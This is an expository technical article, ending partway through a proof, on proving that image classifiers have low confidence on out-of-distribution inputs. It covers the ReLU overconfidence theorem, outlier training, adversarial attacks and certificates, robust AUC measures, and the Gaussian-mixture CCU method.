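# Certified Guarantees of Low Confidence on Out-of-Distribution Inputs

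## Why standard classifiers are confident far from their training data

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one probability for each class on a fixed list. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark dataset of small colour photographs, the list has ten classes, including dogs and trucks, but no option for "none of these". If such a classifier is given a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the ten classes, the probabilities still add up to 1. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tried this with a conventionally trained classifier in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, and it assigned a high probability to one of the ten classes.

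The chimpanzee is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, meaning it belongs to none of the classes. Photographs of the kind the classifier learned to sort are in-distribution. The relevant change here is in meaning, which *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), calls a semantic shift. The survey distinguishes this from covariate shift, where only the appearance changes. A dog drawn as a cartoon is still a dog, and the classifier should recognise it.

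Ideally, a classifier would give every outlier ten nearly equal probabilities. A car or a medical scanner could then call in a person or switch to a safe state whenever no class stood out. Ordinary training does not produce this behavior. For a family of networks that included almost all standard image classifiers in 2019, there is a proof that nearly the opposite happens far enough from the training data, with one class getting almost all of the probability. Research on provably low confidence grew out of that proof, much of it at the University of Tübingen.

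### Logits, confidence and AUC

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K raw scores f_1(x), …, f_K(x) for an input x. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

The confidence Conf(x) is the largest of these K probabilities. Its minimum is 1/K (10% for CIFAR-10), which it reaches only when all the logits are equal. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(f_k(x)) gives p_k(x) = 1 / Σ_l exp(f_l(x) − f_k(x)), so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

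A classifier can detect outliers by rejecting every input whose confidence is below some threshold. The usual score for such a detector is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random outlier. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, 50% is chance level, and below 50% the outliers tend to get higher confidence. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so if dogs are in-distribution and chimpanzees are outliers, a classifier with 99% confidence on every dog and 98% on every chimpanzee has a perfect AUC but is badly overconfident on the chimpanzees.

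*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018; published at CVPR 2019) reports that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test photographs. Its average confidence was 76.4% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs from a hundred other classes), 80.0% on SVHN (images of house numbers), and 82.5% on random noise smoothed slightly to give it some structure. The AUC for separating the CIFAR-10 test photographs from either CIFAR-100 or SVHN was about 85%.

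### The overconfidence theorem

In their main result, Hein and colleagues trace part of this overconfidence to the network's architecture, so those figures may not be solely an accident of training.

Each unit in a ReLU network computes max(0, t), so it is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input along unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, so the whole network is an affine function f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a vector of offsets. There are finitely many such patterns. Each holds on a polytope, a convex region with flat faces, and together the polytopes fill the input space. Convolutions, residual connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLUs all preserve this structure.

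Now take an input x and scale it up, following the ray βx as β grows. A convex region contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region can never enter it again. As the number of regions is finite, the ray runs out of new ones, and from some β onwards it stays in one polytope for good. In that polytope the logits are

f_k(βx) = β (v_k · x) + a_k

with v_k the row of V for class k. Every logit is now a straight line in β with slope v_k · x. Suppose that class k has the steepest slope. Then f_l(βx) − f_k(βx) goes to minus infinity for every other class l, each of the corresponding exponentials goes to zero, and the probability of class k goes to 1.

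The theorem assumes only that V has no two identical rows in any region. It then holds for almost every x, and the exceptions form a set of volume zero on which two classes tie for the steepest slope. The proof needs a weaker condition, that there is no tie for the steepest slope in the region where the ray ends up. If all the rows there were identical, the differences between logits would be constant along the ray, and the confidence would stay at a value set by the offsets.

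A minimal example has one input number x, two classes, and logits x and −x. For positive x, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), which is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.88 at x = 1 and above 0.9999 at x = 5. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, they would give no information about x = 5, yet the confidence there would be higher than at any training point. A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 10, the confidence at x = 5 drops to 0.73, but by x = 50 it is back above 0.9999. Hein and colleagues make the general point that confidence still approaches 1 after such rescaling, but farther from the data.

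ReLU networks are confident far from their training data because their outermost linear pieces slope and extend to infinity, not because they use softmax. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²) centred on the training points x_l, behave in the opposite way. Far from all the training points, every bump approaches zero, so the logits do too, and the confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

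It is unclear how much this matters for images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a ray soon leaves that range. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not directly apply within it. In the paper's experiments, uniform noise images were scaled up to find the smallest factor at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 8.1 for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images. But when their pixel values were forced back into the allowed range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the results, depending on the dataset, still received a confidence above 95%. The construction therefore produced overconfidence on valid images in these tests, although the theorem does not prove that it will.

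A trained network can violate the condition on V. Hein and colleagues thought a violation "hardly imaginable" for a normally trained network with non-constant output, and left open how one might enforce it. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, later tested several kinds of CIFAR-10 models by starting from CIFAR-100 photographs and moving away in 100 random directions. Nearly all the models drifted to maximal confidence, including those with low confidence on the photograph itself. The two exceptions were ProoD, their own design, whose architecture rules out the drift, and GOOD, the method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, which trains an otherwise ordinary ReLU network against a computed bound on its confidence around outliers. In every outer region that Meinke and colleagues inspected, all the units in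 GOOD's second-to-last layer were off. The logits there are constant and all rows of V are zero, and therefore identical, so the theorem does not apply. Nobody designed GOOD to do this, and no proof excludes a direction in which its confidence climbs to 1.

The proof as it stands does not cover networks with other components, such as the smooth activations and attention layers of most transformers, because these networks are not piecewise affine.

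### Training on outliers

If the usual training data leave the network unconstrained elsewhere, an obvious response is to add data from elsewhere. Outlier Exposure (OE), the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, does so with a large and varied set of training outliers. To the usual classification loss it adds, for each outlier z, the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output,

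−(1/K) [log p_1(z) + … + log p_K(z)]

which is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. For CIFAR-10 the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, minus the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. On test outliers of kinds absent from training, the average AUC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, and for a CIFAR-100 classifier from 73.1% to 87.9%. These are large gains, and they are measurements on particular test sets. The choice of training outliers matters a good deal: a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers, and with noise-distorted images the network simply memorised the look of the noise. As for proof, the added loss is an average over finitely many points. A low value at z puts no limit on the confidence at a slightly different image, because the network may be steep there. Nor does OE change the architecture, so the theorem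 applies to an OE network as much as to any other.

Very small changes to an image can make a classifier overconfident. The OE classifier of Bitterwolf and colleagues had low confidence on the original chimpanzee photograph. They then searched for the image on which the classifier was most confident within an l∞ ball of radius 0.01, the set of all images that differ from the original by at most 0.01 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such changes are hardly visible, but they made the OE classifier overconfident.

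Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET), which Hein and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem, brings this search into training. For an outlier z the added loss is

max over all u with ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of log Conf(u)

so that the training pushes down the worst case in a neighbourhood of z and not just the value at z. Computing that maximum exactly is out of reach, and ACET approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD): take a small step in the direction that raises confidence, move back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeat, 40 times in the original version. There the outliers were noise images and ε was 0.3. At test time the authors attacked with 200 steps. The average confidence on attacked noise was 100% for the normal CIFAR-10 network, 98.5% for a network trained on the same noise without the inner search, and 11.2% for ACET, at no cost in test error. On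 CIFAR-100 photographs, on the other hand, ACET's average confidence was 76.4%, the same as for the normal network, so training on noise did nothing for outliers that resemble the real classes. Scaling up noise images still brought the ACET networks to 99.9% confidence, as the theorem predicts, though on CIFAR-10 the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

ACET also gives no guarantee about untested inputs, because the confidence at the point in the ball where PGD stops is at most the true maximum. Training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case confidence. It may do this by reducing confidence throughout the ball, as intended, or by flattening the function around z until PGD has no slope to climb, while a peak remains elsewhere in the ball.

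Later attacks suggest that this worry is justified. In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) ran PGD with 500 steps and 50 random restarts around 200 noise images, counting a success when the confidence passed the median for in-distribution images. The attack always succeeded against OE on all five datasets. Against ACET, now trained with natural images as outliers, it succeeded in 3% of cases on SVHN and 3.5% on CIFAR-100, and never on the other three. ACET did much worse when the attacks started from photographs. Meinke and colleagues retrained it for CIFAR-10 and attacked within a radius of 0.01, using several versions of PGD from varied starting points and a gradient-free method. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution dataset, its AUC fell from 99.3% to 4.6% under attack. Some of this drop may come from the training rather than the better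 attack, since they also found that ACET gives inconsistent results and sometimes ends up with almost no robustness.

### Attacks and certificates

An attack on a region, say the ball around the chimpanzee, returns an actual image in that region with some confidence a. A certificate for the region is a number u together with a proof that no image in it has confidence above u. The true maximum lies between them:

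a ≤ max of Conf over the region ≤ u

The attack shows that the confidence can reach at least a, and the certificate shows that it cannot exceed u. A failed attack is weak evidence that confidence stays low, because a stronger attack may succeed. A stronger attack cannot invalidate a certificate, but the certified bound may be too loose to be useful. For example, a bound of 100% always holds, and it does not establish that the network is overconfident.

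Brute-force testing cannot close the gap. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so testing every combination of their lowest and highest permitted values would take 2^3072 evaluations. Even then, the maximum confidence may not occur at any of those combinations.

On the chimpanzee photograph, ACET and GOOD both keep their confidence low under attack. For GOOD, Bitterwolf and colleagues also proved that no image within 0.01 of the photograph gets more than 22.7% confidence for any class, where the lowest possible value for the top class is 10%. They had no such bound for ACET.

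If an ordinary ReLU network meets the overconfidence theorem's condition, its confidence comes arbitrarily close to 1 in the region beyond some distance from the training data. No upper bound below 100% can therefore be certified for that whole region. The theorem does not rule out a bound on a ball around a single outlier, and a suitably trained ReLU network can have a useful one there. Certifying low confidence across the distant region requires changing the network itself. Meinke and Hein did this by combining the classifier with Gaussian-mixture densities that force the confidence down to 1/K.

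## What a guarantee of low confidence states and how it is scored

The 22.7% bound on the chimpanzee photograph holds for every image within 0.01 of that one picture. A proof that confidence falls to 1/K far from the training data holds for infinitely many inputs, though possibly none of them is a valid image. Researchers call both results guarantees, and they also use the word for statistical results about how often a detector makes mistakes. These guarantees differ in which inputs they cover and in what may vary from one input to the next.

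### Limits, distances and balls

A ray limit reverses the overconfidence theorem:

lim Conf(βx) = 1/K as β → ∞, for every direction x in a stated set

This means that for each such x and each tolerance t > 0, there is a factor β₀ beyond which Conf(βx) stays below 1/K + t. Meinke and colleagues prove a limit of this form for ProoD, for every direction that meets a condition on the network's weights. The factor β₀ may depend on the direction, and the limit gives no upper bound on it.

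A distance bound removes that freedom:

Conf(x) ≤ τ for every x at distance R or more from all the training data

Here R and τ are fixed numbers that do not depend on x. If such an R exists for every τ above 1/K, the ray limits follow, because every ray eventually leaves the bounded region within R of the training data. The ray limits, however, do not imply that such an R exists. For example, a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes could have confidence ½ + ½ exp(−|x₂|). Along every ray off the horizontal axis, |x₂| grows without limit and the confidence falls to ½. But the point (1,000,000, 0.01) has a confidence of 0.995, and points with confidence this high exist at any distance, so no R works.

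For images, the size of R matters as much as whether it exists. The two CIFAR-10 images farthest apart, one all black and one all white, have a Euclidean distance of √3072 ≈ 55.4. A distance bound with a larger R therefore covers no images. A ray limit alone guarantees nothing about any particular image.

A ball guarantee starts from one given outlier z and a radius ε:

Conf(x) ≤ u(z) for every image x with ‖x − z‖∞ ≤ ε

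The certificate is the number u(z), computed separately for each original outlier image z. A deployed classifier that receives a tampered picture can compute its confidence on that picture directly. The certificate adds an upper limit on the classifier's confidence over all pictures that can be made from z by changing each pixel value by at most ε.

The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues defines a robust detector more ambitiously. Its verdict on every input, whether in- or out-of-distribution, must be correct and must stay the same under any perturbation up to the radius. Taken literally, no detector can satisfy this definition. If a photograph of a dog is changed into one of a chimpanzee in steps smaller than ε, at some step an image that belongs to one of the classes is followed by one that does not. The second image must then be judged out-of-distribution to be correct, but in-distribution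 to match the verdict on the first. Ball guarantees avoid this contradiction because they cover only specified outliers.

### Error rates over a distribution

Another approach limits how often a detector errs on random inputs, without guaranteeing the result for any individual input. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) proved a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee of this kind for missed outliers. Their motivating case is a survey of freshwater insects in which some specimens belong to species absent from the classifier's training data.

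They assume a clean sample of n in-distribution inputs and an unlabelled sample of n inputs of which a known share α are outliers. Some detector gives every input an anomaly score, higher for stranger inputs. Let F₀, F_a and F_m be the cumulative distributions of that score for in-distribution inputs, outliers and the mixture. Since F_m = (1 − α)F₀ + αF_a, the distribution for the outliers follows without a single labelled outlier:

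F_a = [F_m − (1 − α)F₀] / α

The algorithm estimates F₀ and F_m from the two samples, picks the largest threshold at which the estimate of F_a is at most q, and flags everything above it. If

n > ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/s)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the detector flags at least a share 1 − q − s of future outliers. The proof uses a known inequality that limits the largest error in each estimated distribution. Dividing by α magnifies those errors, but if each is at most αs/(2 − α), the error in F_a is at most s.

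The magnification increases the number of inputs needed. With s = δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 315,000 inputs in each sample when α = 10% and about 7,900 when α = 50%. Much smaller samples often came close to the target in practice. In a simulation with a target of 98%, 10,000 inputs and 10% outliers gave an average detection rate of 97.5%, though 100 inputs and 1% outliers gave only 71.0%. The theorem holds for a detector of any quality, because a poor one meets the target by raising more false alarms. The false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on a group of standard benchmark datasets. Under a mild condition on the scores, an upper bound on α can replace its exact value, but this also increases false alarms.

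Conformal methods control the opposite error, which is flagging an in-distribution input as an outlier. They rank a new input's anomaly score among the scores of in-distribution calibration inputs and flag the input if its score is in, say, the top 10%. If a new in-distribution input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the method flags it at most 10% of the time. This guarantee doesn't limit how many outliers the detector misses, and a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it.

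Exchangeability is also easily broken. In the preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, calibrated detectors on training data at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The rate on test data was 19.4%, compared with 10.0% when he calibrated on held-out test inputs. He also proves that a harmless drift in the in-distribution inputs cannot always be distinguished from an influx of outliers without labels. In the worst case, a method that uses no labels and keeps its false-alarm rate at or below r under drift can detect at most r / (π + r(1 − π)) of the outliers, where π is their share of the stream. For r = 10% and π = 5%, this limit is 69%.

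Neither error rate limits the worst case. Suppose the input is a single number, the training data lie between −1 and 1, and the outliers are uniformly distributed between 2 and 3. A two-class classifier has 99% confidence on the training range and 50% between 2 and 3, except from 2.500 to 2.501, where it has 100%. It also has 100% confidence beyond 10. Rejecting every input with confidence below 60% catches 99.9% of the outliers with no false alarms. But the ball of radius 0.01 around 2.495 contains inputs with 100% confidence, so no useful certificate exists there. The region beyond 10 rules out both a ray limit and a distance bound, but it does not affect the detection rate because no outliers come from it. A high detection rate requires failures to be rare only under the chosen outlier distribution, and an attacker need not sample from that distribution. Liu and colleagues say that a guarantee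 of this type makes no sense in adversarial settings.

### Guarantees that are true and useless

A classifier that ignores its input and always gives every class probability 1/K has the ray limit, satisfies the distance bound with R = 0, and has a certificate of 1/K, the lowest possible value, on every ball. It can also satisfy either error-rate guarantee, by flagging every input to avoid missed outliers or flagging none to avoid false alarms.

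Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that applying GOOD's certified loss at full strength from the start of training overwhelms the classification loss, and the network collapses to uniform predictions on all inputs and does not recover. To avoid this, they phase the loss in over roughly the first 300 of 900 epochs on CIFAR-10.

The second awkward case is a ball around an outlier that contains a real training image. Even without the CIFAR pictures, 80 Million Tiny Images still includes some photographs of CIFAR-10 classes. Suppose z is one of these, a dog that training treats as an outlier, and a nearly identical CIFAR-10 dog lies within 0.01 of it. A certificate of 20% at z then correctly proves that the classifier's confidence on the CIFAR-10 dog is at most 20%, but the classifier should be confident on that image.

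Such an overlap should be rare at this radius, because all 3,072 numbers would have to match to within about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. The conflict can also arise without an exact overlap, because a network that cannot tell the dogs among its outliers from the dogs in its classes can reduce the certified loss only by lowering its confidence on both. Some outliers are ambiguous even to people. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that in EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters used as outliers for a digit classifier, some examples of i and l look exactly like the digit 1.

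A certificate therefore means little without the confidence the same classifier gives in-distribution images. The 22.7% bound on the chimpanzee is useful if dog images typically get 90% confidence, but not if they get 20%.

### Worst-case, adversarial and guaranteed AUC

The AUC makes this comparison, and researchers have adapted it to perturbed outliers. Let x be a random in-distribution image and z a random outlier. Write M(z) for the highest confidence on any valid image within ε of z, a(z) for the highest that an attack has found there, and u(z) for the certificate. Then, with P for probability:

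AUC = P[Conf(x) > Conf(z)] + ½ P[Conf(x) = Conf(z)]

worst-case AUC = P[Conf(x) > M(z)]

adversarial AUC = P[Conf(x) > a(z)]

guaranteed AUC = P[Conf(x) > u(z)]

M(z) itself is out of reach, but a(z) ≤ M(z) ≤ u(z), and raising an outlier's value can only lower its chance of ranking below x. Hence

guaranteed AUC ≤ worst-case AUC ≤ adversarial AUC

For a method without certificates, u(z) is the trivial 100% and the guaranteed AUC is 0.

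The ordinary AUC includes the term ½ P[Conf(x) = Conf(z)], which gives half credit for ties. A classifier whose confidence is always 1/K therefore scores 50%. A network that rounds its confidence to exactly 100% on most in-distribution images would get a positive guaranteed AUC even from outliers whose certified upper bound is also 100%. Bitterwolf and colleagues drop the tie term and define the conservative AUC as P[Conf(x) > Conf(z)], which is 0 in both cases. The two versions agree for every model in their paper.

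As an example, take four in-distribution images with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, and three outliers:

| Outlier | Clean confidence | Attacked confidence | Certificate | In-distribution images above it: clean, attacked, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 4, 4, 3 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 4, 2, 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Total of 12 pairs | | | | 12, 10, 7 |

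The ordinary AUC is 12/12 = 100%, the adversarial AUC is 10/12 = 83.3% and the guaranteed AUC is 7/12 = 58.3%. The true worst-case AUC lies between the last two. Outlier C adds nothing to the gap between them, even though its certificate is above its attacked confidence, because no in-distribution image has a confidence between 0.15 and 0.20. Outlier B accounts for two of the three uncertain pairs, so a better attack on B or a tighter certificate for it would narrow the range most.

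These scores average over outliers, so the attacker can perturb each outlier in the worst way but cannot choose which one to start from. Meinke and colleagues considered allowing that choice but rejected it, since a single overconfident outlier would bring the score close to zero. Because the scores are averages, a high worst-case AUC does not determine how many attacked outliers pass a fixed threshold, and certified rates at fixed thresholds have mostly been trivial. The guarantee also covers only the perturbations. The test outliers are a sample, and the score can differ on other kinds of outlier.

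### Why attacks overstate robustness on outliers

Outliers are unusually hard to attack because training encourages the classifier to give constant output around them, and where the output is constant, PGD has no gradient to follow. A classifier that is accurate on in-distribution images is unlikely to be constant around those images.

In a small example, a ReLU network has one input x and two logits, 0 and 1000 · max(0, x − 0.5). At x = 0.495 the unit is off, the confidence is 50% and the gradient is zero, so PGD started there with a radius of 0.01 never moves and returns 50%. At x = 0.505, inside the ball, the second logit is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%. A random start would land on the slope a quarter of the time, but random starts can also make things worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that on MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, a large random perturbation often moved the image into a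 flat region.

The attacks started either within 0.01 of the original image or from a version of it with as much extra contrast as the radius allowed. The evaluation also used transfer attacks, which start from the worst images found for other models. CEDA, one of the baselines, directly minimises the log confidence on training outliers, an objective that differs little from OE's. Without the transfer attacks, CEDA appeared much more robust than it was, but OE did not.

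For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a nine-class subset of ImageNet, Meinke and colleagues started their attacks from reduced-contrast images, uniform random points in the ball and copies with very faint noise. Their PGD attack halved its step size whenever a step failed to raise the confidence, and their gradient-free attack made 5,000 queries to the model. For each outlier z, a(z) is the highest confidence any of these attacks reached.

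### Renewed attacks on ACET and ATOM

With these attacks, Meinke and colleagues re-examined ACET and a later method, ATOM, which Chen, Li and colleagues published in 2021. ATOM also trains on attacked outliers, and it mines the training outliers for the most useful ones. Its paper reported nearly perfect adversarial AUCs at a radius of 8/255, about 0.031. Meinke and colleagues took the released ATOM and ACET models, which had trained for that radius, and attacked them at the much easier radius of 0.01. The retrained versions, including the ACET model for CIFAR-10 described earlier, used a radius of 0.01, Meinke and colleagues' own architecture and OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as training outliers. The adversarial AUCs, in percent, were:

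| Model | Other CIFAR set | SVHN | Classroom photographs | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10, released | 14.4 | 8.6 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-10, retrained | 21.7 | 24.1 | 20.1 | 73.2 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10, released | 80.5 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10, retrained | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 40.2 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100, released | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100, retrained | 50.3 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 80.7 |
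| ACET, CIFAR-100, released | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100, retrained | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 12.8 |

The released ATOM model for CIFAR-10 had clean AUCs between 93.7% and 99.7% on the same four sets, so its lack of robustness did not show in the ordinary score. Of the four released models, only ACET on CIFAR-10 was robust. Retraining made ATOM on CIFAR-100 much more robust but less accurate, and had the opposite effect on ACET for CIFAR-10. The differences between the released and retrained models could come from the architecture, the training outliers, the training radius or chance.

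Meinke and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so there is reason to check their comparisons carefully. Their stake in the result matters less for the low scores here, because a weak attack could only have made the models look better.

### Defences of 2025 and 2026

The evidence for newer defences without certificates comes largely from their own developers' attacks. *RODEO* (2025) reports a detection score on CIFAR-10 of 87.4 without an attack and 70.2 under PGD, with training outliers adapted to the target dataset. With plain Gaussian noise as the training outliers, the score under PGD was 15.2. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to argue that adversarial training for classification does not produce robust outlier detection, and that a model must be trained on both attacked in-distribution data and attacked outliers.

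Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, introduce ROSS, a detector that leaves the network unchanged. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of each image and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. With ordinary confidence as the underlying score, ROSS raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 3.8% to 52.7% under attacks of radius 8/255 that increase the outliers' scores. The attack was a 40-step PGD on the underlying score, not the ROSS score, so 52.7% may overstate the defence's robustness. An appendix covers adaptive attacks, which target the defence directly.

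Results on two related problems show how much an adaptive attack can change. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) concerns defects and other anomalies in images. Its adaptive attack mostly lowered the AUC 5 to 10 points further than a 20-step PGD attack, which left the defence weaker but still working. *TriScore* (2026) reports a far larger effect for attacks that make a classifier err without triggering its outlier detector, a different threat from raising an outlier's confidence. On one network, attacking only the classifier left 16.3% of inputs both misclassified and undetected, while attacking the classifier and detector together left 99.3%. The paper concludes that its method is not robust to such a joint attack.

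As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent re-attack of RODEO, HALO or ROSS like the one on ACET and ATOM, although one may have been missed. Their robustness figures are therefore upper bounds, and it is unknown how far they exceed the true values. Stoica and colleagues still suggest ATOM as an option against stronger attacks, even though three of the four released ATOM and ACET models failed at less than a third of the radius they were trained for.

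## Gaussian-mixture densities that force confidence down far from the data

Meinke and Hein get around the overconfidence theorem by keeping the ReLU network unchanged and modifying its output. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), adds two estimated densities, one for in-distribution images and one for outliers. Where the outlier density is much higher than the in-distribution density, CCU replaces the network's probabilities with nearly uniform ones. The paper dates from September 2019 and appeared at ICLR 2020.

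### Averaging the classifier with the uniform distribution

CCU models every input as coming either from the in-distribution or from the outliers. The probability of class k for an input x then has two parts:

P(k | x) = P(k | x, in) · P(in | x) + P(k | x, out) · P(out | x)

The network supplies P(k | x, in), its softmax probability for class k, written s_k(x) from here on. An outlier belongs to no class, so the model sets P(k | x, out) to 1/K for every k. Bayes' rule expresses the other two factors through densities. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the estimated densities of in-distribution images and outliers at x, and let λ = P(out)/P(in) be the ratio of their prior probabilities. CCU then returns

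p_k(x) = [s_k(x) · p_in(x) + (λ/K) · p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]

This is a weighted average of the network's output and the uniform distribution:

p_k(x) = w(x) · s_k(x) + (1 − w(x))/K, with w(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]

Suppose that K = 10, λ = 1 and the network assigns 99% probability to its top class. If the in-distribution density is 100 times the out-distribution density, w is 0.990 and the confidence is 98.1%. If the densities are equal, the confidence is 54.5%. If the out-distribution density is 100 times the in-distribution density, the confidence is 10.9%, close to the minimum of 10%.

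The weight w(x) is the same for all K classes, so it never changes the network's top class. A CIFAR-10 photograph that falls where the out-density dominates keeps its predicted label and loses only confidence. In principle λ should reflect how harmful overconfident mistakes are, but Meinke and Hein used λ = 1 in their experiments.

### The two densities and the distance

The formula gives no guarantee with an arbitrary density estimator. Variational autoencoders, normalizing flows and generative adversarial networks can model images far better than CCU's densities do, but there is no direct way to control the density they assign far from their training data. Earlier work had also found that they can give high densities to images unlike any they were trained on. CCU uses Gaussian mixtures, which are cruder but have an explicit formula everywhere:

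p_in(x) = Σ_j α_j exp(−d(x, μ_j)² / (2σ_j²))

p_out(x) = Σ_l β_l exp(−d(x, ν_l)² / (2θ_l²))

Each mixture has 100 components. Component j of the in-distribution mixture has centre μ_j and width σ_j, and component l of the out-distribution mixture has centre ν_l and width θ_l. The weights α_j and β_l make each density integrate to 1. The paper gives both weights with the wrong power of a determinant, but the error is the same factor in each and cancels in the ratio of the densities.

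The distance d is not the Euclidean one, which is a poor measure of how different two images are. It is

d(x, y) = ‖C^(−1/2) (x − y)‖₂

where C is the covariance matrix of the training images after random cropping and, for CIFAR, flipping. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) divides a displacement along each principal direction of the data by the standard deviation of the data in that direction. If the training images vary with standard deviation 2 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a displacement of 0.1 counts as 0.05 in the first and as 10 in the second.

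A corner pixel that is black in every training digit has zero variance, which would leave C without an inverse. To avoid this, Meinke and Hein raise every eigenvalue of C to at least one millionth of the largest. A displacement of a given length can therefore count at most 1,000 times as much in one direction as in another.

This choice of distance determines which images count as far from the data. Uniform noise tends to lie very far away because its pixels vary independently, while those in photographs mostly do not. A photograph of a chimpanzee tends to lie close because it varies in much the same directions as a photograph of a dog.

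### Joint training

Training maximises the likelihood of the whole model, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers. Write p(x) = [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)] / (1 + λ) for the combined density. The quantity to minimise is the average over labelled training images (x, y) of

−log p_y(x) − log p(x)

plus λ times the average over training outliers z of

−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(z) − log p(z)

If w were 1 everywhere and the density terms were absent, this would be the Outlier Exposure loss. With the densities, training can handle an outlier either by flattening the network's output there, as Outlier Exposure does, or by raising the out-density relative to the in-density.

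The density terms −log p(x) reward a high combined density, whichever mixture supplies it. The initialisation and the classification term keep the in-mixture on in-distribution images. The classification term does this because it is small on a labelled image only if w is large there. Meinke and Hein initialise the mixtures with the EM algorithm, a standard way of fitting them to data, using augmented training images for one and 20,000 outliers for the other. They then train the mixtures with a very small learning rate, because the classification and density terms differ greatly in size. They found it crucial to switch off weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, for the mixtures.

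After every gradient step, training also replaces each out-width θ_l with max{θ_l, 2 · max_j σ_j}. This keeps every out-component at least twice as wide as any in-component, which matters for the proof.

For one in-component of width σ and one out-component of width θ with the same centre, the ratio of in-density to out-density at distance D from that centre is proportional to exp(−D² [1/(2σ²) − 1/(2θ²)]). If θ is larger than σ, the ratio falls to zero as D grows, so w goes to 0 and the confidence goes to 1/K. If θ is smaller, the ratio grows without limit, so w goes to 1 and the network's overconfidence returns. If the widths are equal but the centres differ, the logarithm of the ratio is a linear function of position and increases without limit in half of all directions, so equal widths don't guarantee low confidence either.

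### The far-field theorem

Fix an input z. Let μ and σ be the centre and width of the in-component for which d(z, μ_j)/σ_j is smallest, and let ν, θ and β be the centre, width and weight of the out-component that contributes most to p_out(z). Let x* be the training image nearest to z. Write A for the sum of all the weights α_j, and set

Δ = θ²/σ² − 1

L = log[(K − 1) A / (ε λ β)]

for a tolerance ε > 0 small enough that L is positive. With its constants corrected, Theorem 3.1 of Meinke and Hein is as follows. If every out-component is wider than every in-component and

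d(z, x*) ≥ d(x*, μ) + d(μ, ν) · [2/Δ + 1/√Δ] + θ √(2/Δ) · √L

then Conf(z) ≤ (1 + ε)/K.

The proof begins with the ratio r = p_in(z)/p_out(z). No softmax probability exceeds 1, so

Conf(z) ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K r/λ) / (1 + r/λ) ≤ (1/K) · [1 + (K − 1) r/λ]

The last step holds because the middle fraction equals 1 + (K − 1)(r/λ)/(1 + r/λ), and dropping the denominator 1 + r/λ can only make it larger. So we only need to show that (K − 1) r/λ ≤ ε.

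Next comes a bound on r. The chosen in-component has the largest exponential of all the in-components, so p_in(z) is at most A times that exponential. The out-density is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. With D = d(z, μ), this gives

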